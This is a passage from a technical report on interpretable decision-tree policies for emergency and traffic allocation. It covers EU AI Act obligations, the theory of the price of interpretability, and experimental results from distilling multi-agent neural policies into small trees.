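| 13 | Providers must make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Providers must design it so that people can oversee it and can disregard or reverse its output | 2 December 2027 |
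| 26 | Organisations using it must assign oversight to competent people with authority, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Organisations using it must, on request, explain its role in certain harmful decisions and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, formally |

None of these articles requires an interpretable policy. Article 14 refers to interpretation tools, so a black box with a good post-hoc explanation could presumably comply. The Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Stanford's formula would probably have been exempt from all four duties, while a small decision tree learned from data would not.

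The high-risk list, Annex III, includes emergency dispatch and public benefits. Examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that rank applicants for social housing, allocate limited home-care hours or prioritise patients in emergency departments. Systems that schedule medical appointments fall outside the dispatch and triage category, which suggests that a planner like the one for Stanford's heart-ultrasound laboratory would too. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

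It is less clear whether ambulance stationing counts as high-risk. The European Commission treats a wildfire system as high-risk if it clearly recommends where to send staff. It exempts one that interprets weather risks to help officials pre-position firefighters, provided that analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its assessment. The Nashville planners look closer to the high-risk system, because their output is the allocation itself. The relief centres' policies divide goods between centres without assessing any individual's eligibility, so they may fall outside the benefits category, even though they affect who receives aid.

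The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply to allocation because it protects a person who is subject to a decision. Someone who waits too long because an ambulance moved to another depot an hour earlier was arguably not subject to any decision.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the amendment left the Act's core obligations unchanged, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that it added no new uses to Annex III.

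Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The right therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027, though a court might see it differently. Data protection law already offers some protection, but Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the relevant article covers only solely automated decisions. It would not cover a system if a dispatcher genuinely chooses whether to accept or reject each recommendation.

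Under the amended text, a system that entered service before the new date must meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that introduced an opaque dispatch policy in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties applied.

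## Does interpretability have to cost performance?

Rudin's rule against black boxes applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, which many researchers have assumed is rare. A widely copied chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows explainability falling as performance rises. But Rudin noted in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the preprint of her critique, that the chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

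### Choosing from a smaller set

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all possible policies for a task, and let $\Pi_I$ contain the ones that operators can read, such as every decision tree with at most seven questions. If $R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} R(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi)$$

because every readable policy is also in the larger set. The difference between the two sides is the price of interpretability. It can't be negative, but it can be zero. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, puts the same idea in terms of overlapping sets: collect every model that is almost as accurate as the best one, and interpretability has a price only if none of them is interpretable. Suppose the best possible ambulance policy averages 280 seconds per response, and the agency ignores differences of up to 3 seconds. Interpretability then costs nothing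 that the agency cares about, provided that at least one readable policy averages 283 seconds or less.

The term itself comes from Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, who treat the price as a curve. They give each model $m$ a cost $c(m)$, such as its number of errors, and an interpretability loss $\mathcal{L}(m)$, which for a decision tree can simply be the number of splits. They then solve

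$$\min_m \; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell$$

for each limit $\ell$. The solutions show how much performance each additional split buys. Anyone who quotes a single price has therefore already chosen a size limit and a measure of interpretability.

The choice of interpretability measure matters too. In one example from Bertsimas and colleagues, the best formula for a child's age is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight (both rescaled), with a mean squared error of 0.25. Reading the height term first gives a rough but sensible formula, with an error of 1.13. Reading the weight term first gives a formula in which heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is worse than the 2.04 from using no information. The researchers therefore propose measures that also count the errors of these partial formulas. But choosing the best possible first step, with an error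 of 0.42, leads to a less accurate two-step formula, with an error of 0.39 instead of 0.25.

All of this concerns the model alone, but an agency cares about the decisions people make with it. Some writers have suggested that accuracy should come first in diagnosis, while in allocation people may accept a less accurate model for the sake of fair procedure. Fazelpour objects that this assumes a loss of accuracy in the model causes an equal loss in the decisions. The decisions could even improve if operators use a readable model better.

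### When the smaller set does better

Nobody gets to deploy the best policy in a set. They deploy the one that their training method found, and with limited data the two can be far apart. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed this gap for models that sort cases into two categories. They split a learned model's expected error into two parts:

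- **approximation error**, which is the error of the best model in the set;
- **estimation error**, which is the extra error from picking a different model because the training data were limited.

Restricting the set of models cannot lower the approximation error. It often lowers the estimation error, because a less flexible set has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. For a learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors, the estimation error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases and $C$ is the largest number of cases that the set's models can label in every possible way. A subset never has a larger $C$ than the full set.

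In an invented example, the best neural network would be wrong in 10% of cases and the best small tree in 12%. With a few hundred training cases, estimation error might add 5 percentage points for the network and 1 for the tree, so the tree would be more accurate, with an error rate of 13% against 15%. With a hundred thousand cases, estimation error might almost vanish for both, and the network would be more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible, which explains why some studies find a trade-off and others don't.

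The argument needs some adjustment for reinforcement learning, where a simulator can generate as many episodes as the computing budget allows. That should shrink the small tree's advantage. But the simulator is built from records, which may be scarce, as in the heart-ultrasound study. Simulating more days can't correct the simulator's errors, and a flexible network has more ways to exploit them. Simplicity isn't much protection, though, since the failing policy in the capacity-sharing case could have been as simple as "always ask for the maximum".

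Requiring an interpretable rule can also increase computing time, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy, because a readable rule may exist without anyone having a practical way to find it. One example is a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "send a second crew if the call is a fire at night, or a crash on a motorway, or a fall involving an elderly patient". No known efficient method can find a good rule of this form for every dataset, and computer scientists have strong reasons to think that none exists. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the problem can be solved efficiently if the learner may write its answer as a long list of "this or this or this" conditions that must all hold. With ten yes-or-no features, there are $(2 \times 10)^3 = 8{,}000$ such conditions to choose from.

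### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin's reason for expecting the price to be low is known as the Rashomon set argument, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for the observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review of the field's principles and challenges, defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss, or error on the training data, is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

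$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration and $f^*$ is the best of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Limited, noisy data can't distinguish between many reasonably accurate models, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large set is likely to contain some complicated model together with all the models close to it.
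3. Complicated functions usually have simpler ones nearby, as a wavy curve has a smoother curve running through it.
4. At least one of those simpler functions is therefore in the set, and it is both simple and accurate.

Semenova and colleagues proved a version of this under fairly weak assumptions, though the proof requires the set to be large. Rudin originally presented the conclusion as probable, and her evidence came from prediction tasks. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Cleaning the data helped more, and the team could do that because they understood the models. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

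Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models overfit, so analysts have to use simpler ones, many of which perform about equally well. She concedes that the effect may be weaker where outcomes aren't noisy, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. She also argues that researchers have often tested poor decision trees. CART, the standard method since 1984, chooses one split at a time and never reconsiders the tree as a whole, so a CART tree that performs badly is weak evidence that no good tree exists.

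Recommendations to use interpretable models have become stronger. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions and that there is often no excuse for a black box. However, finding every near-optimal small tree for a dataset still takes immense memory and computing time, according to *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). The paper's approximate method recovers almost all of these trees with a small fraction of the memory and time, but it works on prediction datasets, not on policies.

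Emergency calls are noisy, which favours the argument, but a simulator can average over thousands of days and detect differences between policies that would not show up in a small dataset. A bigger problem is inferring that a model close to a good one is about as good. Changing a predictor's answer in 2% of cases changes its accuracy by at most two percentage points, but a policy that changes its action in 2% of situations may end up in situations that the original policy would never have reached, and its return can fall much further.

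### Small trees in sequential problems

There is less evidence on policies, and some of it concerns a different question. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert and used formal verification to find those that behaved identically. These networks relied on different features, so the Rashomon effect exists for policies in that sense. But finding networks that behave identically doesn't show whether a simpler policy would perform as well.

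Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tested this much more directly. They wrote the problem as a single optimisation, with variables for how often the policy takes each action in each state and constraints that force every action to follow a single small tree. Given enough time, a solver finds the best tree of that size and proves that no better one exists. This separates the performance lost by using a small tree from any loss caused by a particular training method.

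Trees with seven decision nodes came close to the unrestricted optimum in 8 of 13 environments. All 13 were small problems with one decision-maker and known transition probabilities. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) report in *SPOT* that this approach is feasible up to roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states. Their own method alternates between valuing the current tree and finding the best tree given those values, and runs about ten times faster. Nashville's ambulance problem is still far beyond either method.

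In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2018) studied decisions about when to stop waiting, such as when a patient should accept an organ or an investor should exercise a financial option. They expected interpretability to reduce performance in general, but in tests on option pricing their trees beat two leading methods that aren't interpretable. This is consistent with the inequality, because those methods only approximate the best policy. Ciocan and Mišić also proved that a sufficiently deep tree can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, so any loss of performance in these problems comes from keeping the tree small.

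Simple rules also performed about as well as neural networks in the heart-ultrasound laboratory and in several of the Seattle ambulance tests, but neither result rules out some loss in performance.

### Why the best tree is hard to find

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) present the most relevant theory in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*. In each period, their tree policy sorts the possible states into groups and takes the same action for every state in a group. They consider one decision-maker who sees the full state, and prove that tree policies are less well behaved than unrestricted ones in several ways.

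Finding the best tree policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. With a single period, the task is equivalent to fitting the best classification tree, which was already known to be NP-hard. States correspond to data points, actions to labels, and costs to the penalties for wrong labels. In this case, once the tree's questions are fixed, the best action for each leaf is easy to work out. With several periods, even choosing the leaf actions can be hard, as Ciocan and Mišić showed for stopping problems. The problem is also hard for teams, since a single agent is a team of one. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and solvers can still handle many small problems.

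The best tree can also depend on where the process starts. Suppose one leaf contains two states. Action 1 costs 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, while action 2 costs 10 in the first and 0 in the second. An unrestricted policy picks the zero-cost action in each state, whatever their probabilities, but the tree has to pick one action for both. If the first state occurs 70% of the time, action 1 is better, with an average cost of 3 against 7. If it occurs 30% of the time, action 2 is better by the same margin. A tree optimized for ordinary mornings may therefore not be the best one for the morning after a storm, even if the simulator describes both perfectly.

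History can matter for a similar reason. In another example from the proof, the process starts in state X or state Y with equal probability and then moves to one of three states that share a leaf:

| Second state | Chance from X | Chance from Y | Cost of action 2 | Cost of action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 90% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| R | 0% | 90% | 0 | 10 |

A policy that remembers the starting state chooses action 3 after X and action 2 after Y, and pays nothing. A policy without memory has to choose the same action after both, and pays 4.5 on average. Unrestricted policies don't need memory here because the current state contains everything relevant. The tree discards some of that information when it groups the states, and memory restores it. Unfortunately, memory also makes the policy harder to read. (At least the best tree policy never needs to choose actions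 at random.)

These results cast doubt on the approach of computing the best unrestricted policy and then fitting a tree to its decisions in each period. The unrestricted policy's action today is best only if the same policy also makes tomorrow's decisions. For example, it might leave a district without a crew because it can identify exactly when to send one back. If the small tree can't identify that moment, copying the decision to leave is a mistake.

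Grand-Clément and colleagues instead work backwards. They fit a tree for the last period, calculate how well it would perform, and use that result to choose the tree for the period before. Each tree therefore accounts for the actual, imperfect decisions that will follow it. The method hasn't yet chosen the earlier decisions, so it can't account for them and gives every state equal weight. As a result, it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree, although the team used it to produce readable rules for allocating ventilators.

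Vos and Verwer also found that decision trees trained to imitate a black box wasted some of their few questions on states that the finished tree never reached. Xiong and colleagues conclude more generally that imitation can be counterproductive, because the best readable policy may behave quite differently from the best black box.

### Two crews with one question each

With several agents, a copied decision can also stop making sense because a colleague's decision has changed. In this invented example, two crews serve two zones, A and B. One zone is busy and the other is quiet, and one crew is nearer to the busy zone. This gives four equally likely situations. Each crew sees which zone is busy and whether it is the nearer crew, and then drives to A or B. The team scores:

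- 10 if the nearer crew takes the busy zone and the other takes the quiet one;
- 8 if they are swapped;
- 6 if both go to the busy zone;
- 4 if both go to the quiet zone.

The best policy always scores 10, but each crew's tree has to ask two questions before it reaches an action:

```
Is zone A the busy one?
  yes: Are you the nearer crew?
         yes: drive to A
         no:  drive to B
  no:  Are you the nearer crew?
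         yes: drive to B
         no:  drive to A
```

Now suppose each crew may ask only one question. A crew that asks which zone is busy and always drives there agrees with the best policy when it is the nearer crew, which is half the time. A crew that always drives to the quiet zone agrees in the other half. Asking only "are you the nearer crew?" doesn't help, because the answer doesn't reveal which zone is busy. Every one-question tree agrees with the best policy in exactly two of the four situations, so all of them have a fidelity of 50%. Their scores are very different:

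| Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Fidelity of each crew | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-question tree | Two-question tree | 100% | 10 |
| Always the busy zone | Always the quiet zone | 50% | 9 |
| Always the busy zone | Always the busy zone | 50% | 6 |
| Always the quiet zone | Always the quiet zone | 50% | 4 |

No pair of one-question trees can average more than 9. The team scores 10 only when both crews act as the best policy would, which happens in at most two situations, and it scores at most 8 in the others. Requiring interpretable trees of this size therefore lowers the best possible average by one point. A designer whose trees send both crews to the busy zone would lose four points and might blame interpretability for all four, although three would come from a poor choice of trees.

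A method that distils each crew's policy separately and judges the result by fidelity cannot rank the pair that scores 9 above the pair that scores 6. Counting the situations in which both crews agree with the best policy at once would help a little, because the good pair gets 50% on that measure and both bad pairs get zero. But it would not separate the two bad pairs, even though one scores two points more than the other. Only measuring the return ranks all the pairs correctly, so some researchers try to bound the return gap directly.

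The example also shows how a greedy method can miss a good tree. Neither question alone raises fidelity above the 50% that a crew gets by always driving to A, so a method that requires each split to improve fidelity immediately would stop before finding the two-question tree that is right every time.

The performance lost by using a tree also depends on which actions it can choose from. If the actions were "drive to the busy zone" and "drive to the quiet zone", the tree would only need to test whether a crew was the nearer one for the team to score 10. The crew would still need to know which zone was busy, but the tree wouldn't need to test for it. Rudin limited her claim to data with meaningful features, and for policies the same condition seems to apply to the actions.

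## How much is lost when a deep multi-agent policy is copied into decision trees?

Nobody can compute the best readable policy for a team of realistic size, so researchers usually start from a neural policy that already works, called the expert, and train small decision trees, called surrogates, to copy it. They usually measure the drop in performance by the return gap, which is the expert's return minus the surrogates' return. In published tests with two to seven agents, the trees sometimes did much worse than their experts and sometimes did better. Much of this variation comes from the copying method and the quality of the expert.

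### Letting the tree make its own mistakes

The simplest way to copy an expert policy is to record its decisions and fit a tree to the records. But the records cover only situations the expert gets into. A small tree makes mistakes that the expert wouldn't, and one mistake can lead to a situation the records don't cover. If an expert policy for positioning ambulances never leaves the north of a city uncovered, its records don't show how to recover when the tree does.

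Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for single agents called VIPER, which lets the tree act during training. It works in rounds:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator. In the first round this is the expert, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. For every situation that comes up, the expert network computes the action it would have taken.
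3. These pairs of situations and actions join the records from earlier rounds.
4. The algorithm draws a training sample from the records, favouring situations where a bad action is costly.
5. It fits a new tree to that sample with the standard CART method.

After the last round, VIPER tests the trees in fresh simulations and keeps the best one. Everything except the weighting in step 4 comes from an older algorithm, DAgger. The weight of a situation $s$ is

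$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s, a)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The first term is the return if the expert simply carries on, and the second is the return if it first takes the worst available action. If the worst action costs ten minutes of response time in one situation and one minute in another, the first situation is ten times as likely to enter the sample. The tree then spends its few questions where they matter most. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

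Weighting helps because agreement with the expert is a poor guide to return, even for one agent. An example from Bastani and colleagues can be simplified to a corridor, with numbers added for illustration. The expert walks left and takes a door just before the end, for a reward of 99, while the far right end gives 98.5. A copy that always walks left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the door, so it misses the door and earns nothing. One that always walks right earns 98.5, even though the expert would turn back at almost every step.

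Bastani and colleagues prove that the return gap between the expert and the tree equals the expected total, over an episode, of $V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi^*}(s, \hat\pi(s))$ in the situations the tree reaches, where $\hat\pi(s)$ is the tree's choice. Each term is the return lost if the tree makes that choice and the expert then takes over. This total is hard to minimise directly, so VIPER uses the loss from the worst action as an upper limit. The limit can be loose, since a situation with one disastrous action gets a large weight even if no tree would ever choose that action. The performance guarantee for the general method also requires a kind of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for decision trees, so the support for VIPER's trees comes from experiments.

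In the largest set of experiments, Kohler and colleagues distilled single-agent experts into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. Training the copies on their own mistakes worked better than plain imitation. The copies almost always matched their experts on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games.

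### When the teammates are trees too

Milani and colleagues adapted VIPER to teams in two ways. Their simpler method, IVIPER, runs VIPER for each agent separately while the other agents remain neural experts. Agent $i$'s weight is the cost of its own worst action when everyone else acts as the expert would:

$$w_i(s) = V_i^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^{\pi^*}(s, a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

$a_{-i}^*$ stands for the other agents' expert actions. Using these actions suits a team in which only one agent will become a tree. If every agent becomes a tree, each one has to work with teammates that behave differently from those it trained with.

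MAVIPER, the other method, trains the trees together and runs them all in the simulator at once. The weight is the loss from agent $i$'s worst action, averaged over everything its teammates might do. MAVIPER grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it uses a temporary tree to predict what each agent's finished tree would do in every recorded situation. It then discards the situations in which more than one agent would choose the wrong action, because one agent's correct action may be worth little if its teammates fail.

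HYDRAVIPER, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, puts the coordination into the weights alone. It averages the Q-values of all the agents in a team, written $\bar{Q}$, and looks for the worst *joint* action:

$$w(s) = \bar{V}^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_{a_1, \dots, a_N} \bar{Q}^{\pi^*}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

Each tree then trains separately, which is fast, but on the same weighted sample as its teammates.

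An invented example shows what the three weights do. Two crews, A and B, share a district, and the expert keeps both there, for a return of −20. If one leaves, the return is −21, because the other covers for it. If both leave, it is −40. In another situation, only A is near any demand, and A's wrong action costs 5 whatever B does. Crew A's weights are:

| Situation | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
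|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews share the district | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Only A is near any demand | 5 | 5 | 5 |

IVIPER treats the shared district as unimportant because an expert teammate would make up for A's mistake. But two small trees can easily make the same mistake at once. MAVIPER's 10 is the average of 1, if B stays, and 19, if B leaves. HYDRAVIPER gives the district the most weight, but the drawback of its shared sample is that B's tree also trains on the situation where B's action makes no difference.

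HYDRAVIPER saves simulation time too. After each round, it estimates how much of its data comes from situations where the choice of joint action matters little, and runs only enough new simulations to replace that data. This leaves more of the budget for later rounds, when the trees behave more like the final ones. To choose among the sets of trees from all rounds, it gives extra test runs to those that have done well or have rarely been tested, instead of testing all equally.

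The search for the worst joint action grows exponentially with the number of agents. One test with seven traffic lights had 1,944 joint actions. HYDRAVIPER can shrink the search by splitting the agents into smaller teams, based on either their location or how strongly they affect each other's Q-values. Splitting the seven lights into two teams cut the largest set of joint actions to 72 and the running time by up to 47%, while queues stayed similar. Random splits gave much less consistent results.

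### Three small games

Milani and colleagues tested IVIPER and MAVIPER in 2022 on three games in which simulated agents move around a flat area:

- In **physical deception**, two defenders cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which one is real.
- In **cooperative navigation**, three agents have to cover three targets without colliding.
- In **predator-prey**, two slow predators chase two faster prey around obstacles.

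When a tree of depth six replaced a single agent, MAVIPER kept more than 75% of the expert's performance in every game. IVIPER did too, except in the role of the adversary. These figures are flattering, because the remaining agents were still neural networks and could compensate for the tree. An agency that wanted readable policies would presumably replace the whole team. The researchers tested this as well, and with trees of depth four playing against expert opponents the results were:

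| Team replaced | Measure | Expert | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Episodes with both targets covered | 90% | 76% | 32% | 26% |
| Predators | Catches per episode | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Prey | Times caught per episode (lower is better) | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 |

MAVIPER's defenders and prey came fairly close to the experts' performance, but its predators, which have to trap the prey together, made almost 50% fewer catches than the experts. IVIPER lost far more performance wherever the agents had to coordinate.

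The defenders' trees suggest why. Each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on the position of a different target. Both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on the real target's position, like the two crews in the earlier example that both drive to the busy zone. Performance fell when Milani and colleagues removed either the joint predictions or the new weights from MAVIPER.

The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. With trees of depth six, defenders trained with plain imitation, IVIPER or MAVIPER earned about the same reward in the game, but the MAVIPER defenders covered both targets in a significantly larger share of episodes. Teams with similar rewards can therefore differ greatly in how well they achieve what the designers wanted.

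### Trees of depth four against their experts

Chen and colleagues repeated two of the games and added two traffic simulations modelled on real roads. One covers three intersections in Cologne during the morning rush hour, and the other covers seven in Ingolstadt in the afternoon. Each agent controls the lights at one intersection. They limited the trees to depth four and ran each method ten times. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals, with the plain-imitation results from the Chen and colleagues preprint:

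| Task | Expert | Plain imitation | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 ± 1.7 | 221.2 ± 8.6 | 160.9 ± 4.3 | 144.4 ± 2.1 | 144.5 ± 2.7 |
| Physical deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 6.27 ± 0.43 | 6.94 ± 0.52 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 7.72 ± 0.53 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 ± 2.5 | 137.7 ± 0.6 | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 16.7 ± 1.5 |
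| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 ± 1.1 | 169.4 ± 5.3 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 19.8 ± 1.5 |

HYDRAVIPER's trees performed clearly worse than the expert in cooperative navigation, where their penalty was 18% higher, and clearly better in Ingolstadt, where queues were 14% shorter. Their reward was 6% lower in physical deception and their queues were 12% shorter in Cologne, but both differences could be due to chance because the intervals overlap. The set-up suggests that each task had one trained expert. If so, the intervals don't account for how much experts vary between training runs.

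The copying method mattered more than the restriction to small trees. When trees of depth four were trained to control traffic by plain imitation, queues were more than seven times as long as under the expert network. Trees of the same depth trained by other methods did as well as the network or better.

The traffic results also qualify the 2022 findings. MAVIPER's average queues were longer than IVIPER's in both cities, so growing trees jointly doesn't reliably improve coordination. The intervals overlap here too, but MAVIPER didn't repeat the large advantage it had in physical deception. HYDRAVIPER's team-based weights seem to account for much of its success. Replacing them with IVIPER's weights made the results worse, though less so in Cologne, where traffic varies a lot from run to run.

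HYDRAVIPER was also the fastest method in every task. These times cover the copying only, not the training of the expert:

| Task | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 41 min | 5.9 h | 3.4 min | 3.0 min |
| Physical deception | 34 min | 3.3 h | 20 min | 6.5 min |
| Cologne | 9.4 h | 10.4 h | 3.8 h | 31 min |
| Ingolstadt | 21.1 h | 16.3 h | 3.1 h | 1.8 h |

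The small budget allowed a fifth of the simulations in the games and a tenth in the traffic tasks. Performance barely changed in cooperative navigation (144.8) and fell somewhat in physical deception (7.12). Average queues grew to 18.8 in Cologne and 21.9 in Ingolstadt, still slightly shorter than the experts'. Faster training is useful to an agency that wants to inspect a set of trees, object to something and train a new set the same day.

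In cooperative navigation tests with the small budget, trees of depth five did slightly worse than trees of depth four, perhaps because they needed more data. The 18% loss may not be the smallest possible with trees of depth four, since nobody knows how well the best team of such trees would do.

### Why a copy can beat its expert

The return gap compares the trees with one particular network, which may be far from the best possible policy. Let $R_{\text{best}}$ be the highest return that any policy can achieve and $R_{\text{tree}}$ the highest that trees of the permitted size can achieve. Then the gap between an expert $\pi^*$ and its copy $\hat\pi$ is

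$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) = (R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{tree}}) + (R_{\text{tree}} - R(\hat\pi)) - (R_{\text{best}} - R(\pi^*))$$

The first bracket is the loss from requiring an interpretable policy, the second is the loss from imperfect copying, and the third is the expert's own shortfall. None of them can be negative. The copy outperforms the expert whenever the expert's shortfall is larger than the other two losses combined. The Ingolstadt result therefore shows that the expert had room for improvement, but it doesn't show that requiring interpretability caused no loss.

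A better expert can make the gap look worse even as the tree improves. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues' tree earned 4,014 against its expert's 4,189, a loss of 4%. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report a tree that earned 5,023 against 8,898, a loss of 44%. The second tree had a much larger gap but a higher return, because its expert was so much stronger. (The comparison is rough, since the studies may have used different versions of the benchmark.)

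It is still odd that a tree trained to copy an expert's decisions can outperform the expert. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), a single-agent study of a simulated power grid, offers some explanations. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a network to reroute electricity when lines came close to overloading, then copied it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. It chose the network's most likely action in only 78.3% of test situations.

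The researchers point out that the network's training had only partly converged, so it still chose actions partly at random, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same situation. They had also trained the tree only on situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so it didn't use splits on quiet periods. The variables that describe how the grid is connected, which suit a tree's yes-or-no splits, may also contain a simple signal that the network used less.

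A collection of 100 much larger trees did just as well as the single tree, so the single tree's small size was probably not what helped. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how well the network does when it always takes its most likely action, which would have shown how much of the gain came from removing randomness. They also caution that longer training might change the result.

Ringer and Tokic found a similar reversal in a simulated moon landing, where the tree scored 233 and its expert 149. They suggest the expert had overfitted, but they didn't test this. In most of their ten tasks the scores were close, but on a walking robot the tree scored less than half as much as its expert.

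Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of these explanations applies to traffic. Selection is another possible explanation, because HYDRAVIPER tests the sets of trees from 100 rounds and keeps the one with the best return. It therefore searches for performance as well as for a good copy, and the expert doesn't appear to have been selected in a similar way. IVIPER's trees also had slightly shorter average queues than the expert in Ingolstadt, which again suggests that the expert could be beaten. A stronger expert might reverse the result.

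There is also some direct evidence that the copying itself loses performance. On small single-agent problems, Vos and Verwer found that VIPER's trees were not the best possible for their size. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), methods like VIPER produce poor policies when a tree can't approximate the expert well. An alternative is to train the tree without an expert. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained whole trees directly on the reward and got results competitive with imitation, though again for single agents.

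### From seven intersections to a city

Chen and colleagues believed their seven intersections were the largest coordinated team to which anyone had applied interpretable MARL. Neural traffic controllers often handle dozens or hundreds of intersections, and one simulation had 2,510. More recent work hasn't used much larger teams. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of teams of five to seven drones into far larger trees.

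Grouping agents might make a city manageable. Each region in the earlier ambulance example had 360 possible assignments, fewer than the 1,944 joint actions in Ingolstadt, so HYDRAVIPER could plausibly compute its weights for one region at a time. But when it works team by team, it assumes that agents outside the team act as the neural experts would, both in the weights and in the final choice of trees. This is IVIPER's assumption, applied to teams instead of individuals. It did no visible harm with two teams in Ingolstadt. In a city with fifty regions, trees would control nearly all the agents outside a given team, and small errors could add up across regional borders.

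The type of task probably matters as much as the number of agents. If a tree controlling a traffic light makes a poor choice, the resulting queue appears in its next input, and it can clear the queue at its next decision. Ambulance crews, however, have to divide places among themselves, and one crew may be unable to see that another has made a mistake. Cooperative navigation is the most similar of the four tasks to the ambulance problem, and the only one where every method did clearly worse than the expert.

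The 18% figure shouldn't be applied to ambulances, though. The agents in that game observe positions, and a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many tests to find which agent is nearest to a target. A dispatch system could give the tree travel times directly, which might make the policy easier to copy. But a real allocation problem could also be harder, because the game has no emergency calls, no shortage of vehicles and only 25 steps per episode.

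In the traffic tests, Chen and colleagues also compared their trees only with the neural expert and other distilled trees, not with a conventional signal plan or a simple rule such as giving green to the longest queue. An agency therefore can't tell from these tests whether the network, or a tree that matches it, would control traffic better than those simpler methods.

The researchers also didn't ask anyone to read the trees. They show one from Ingolstadt, and it looks sensible. Its first split depends on whether more than one vehicle is waiting to turn left out of a side street. If so, the tree mostly favours the turning traffic, and otherwise it mostly favours traffic on the main road. Chen and colleagues suggest that traffic engineers could reason about trees like this and supervise them, but acknowledge that a user study would be needed to find out whether the trees help people understand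 the policies.

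## Are the extracted policies small enough to read and reliable enough to check?

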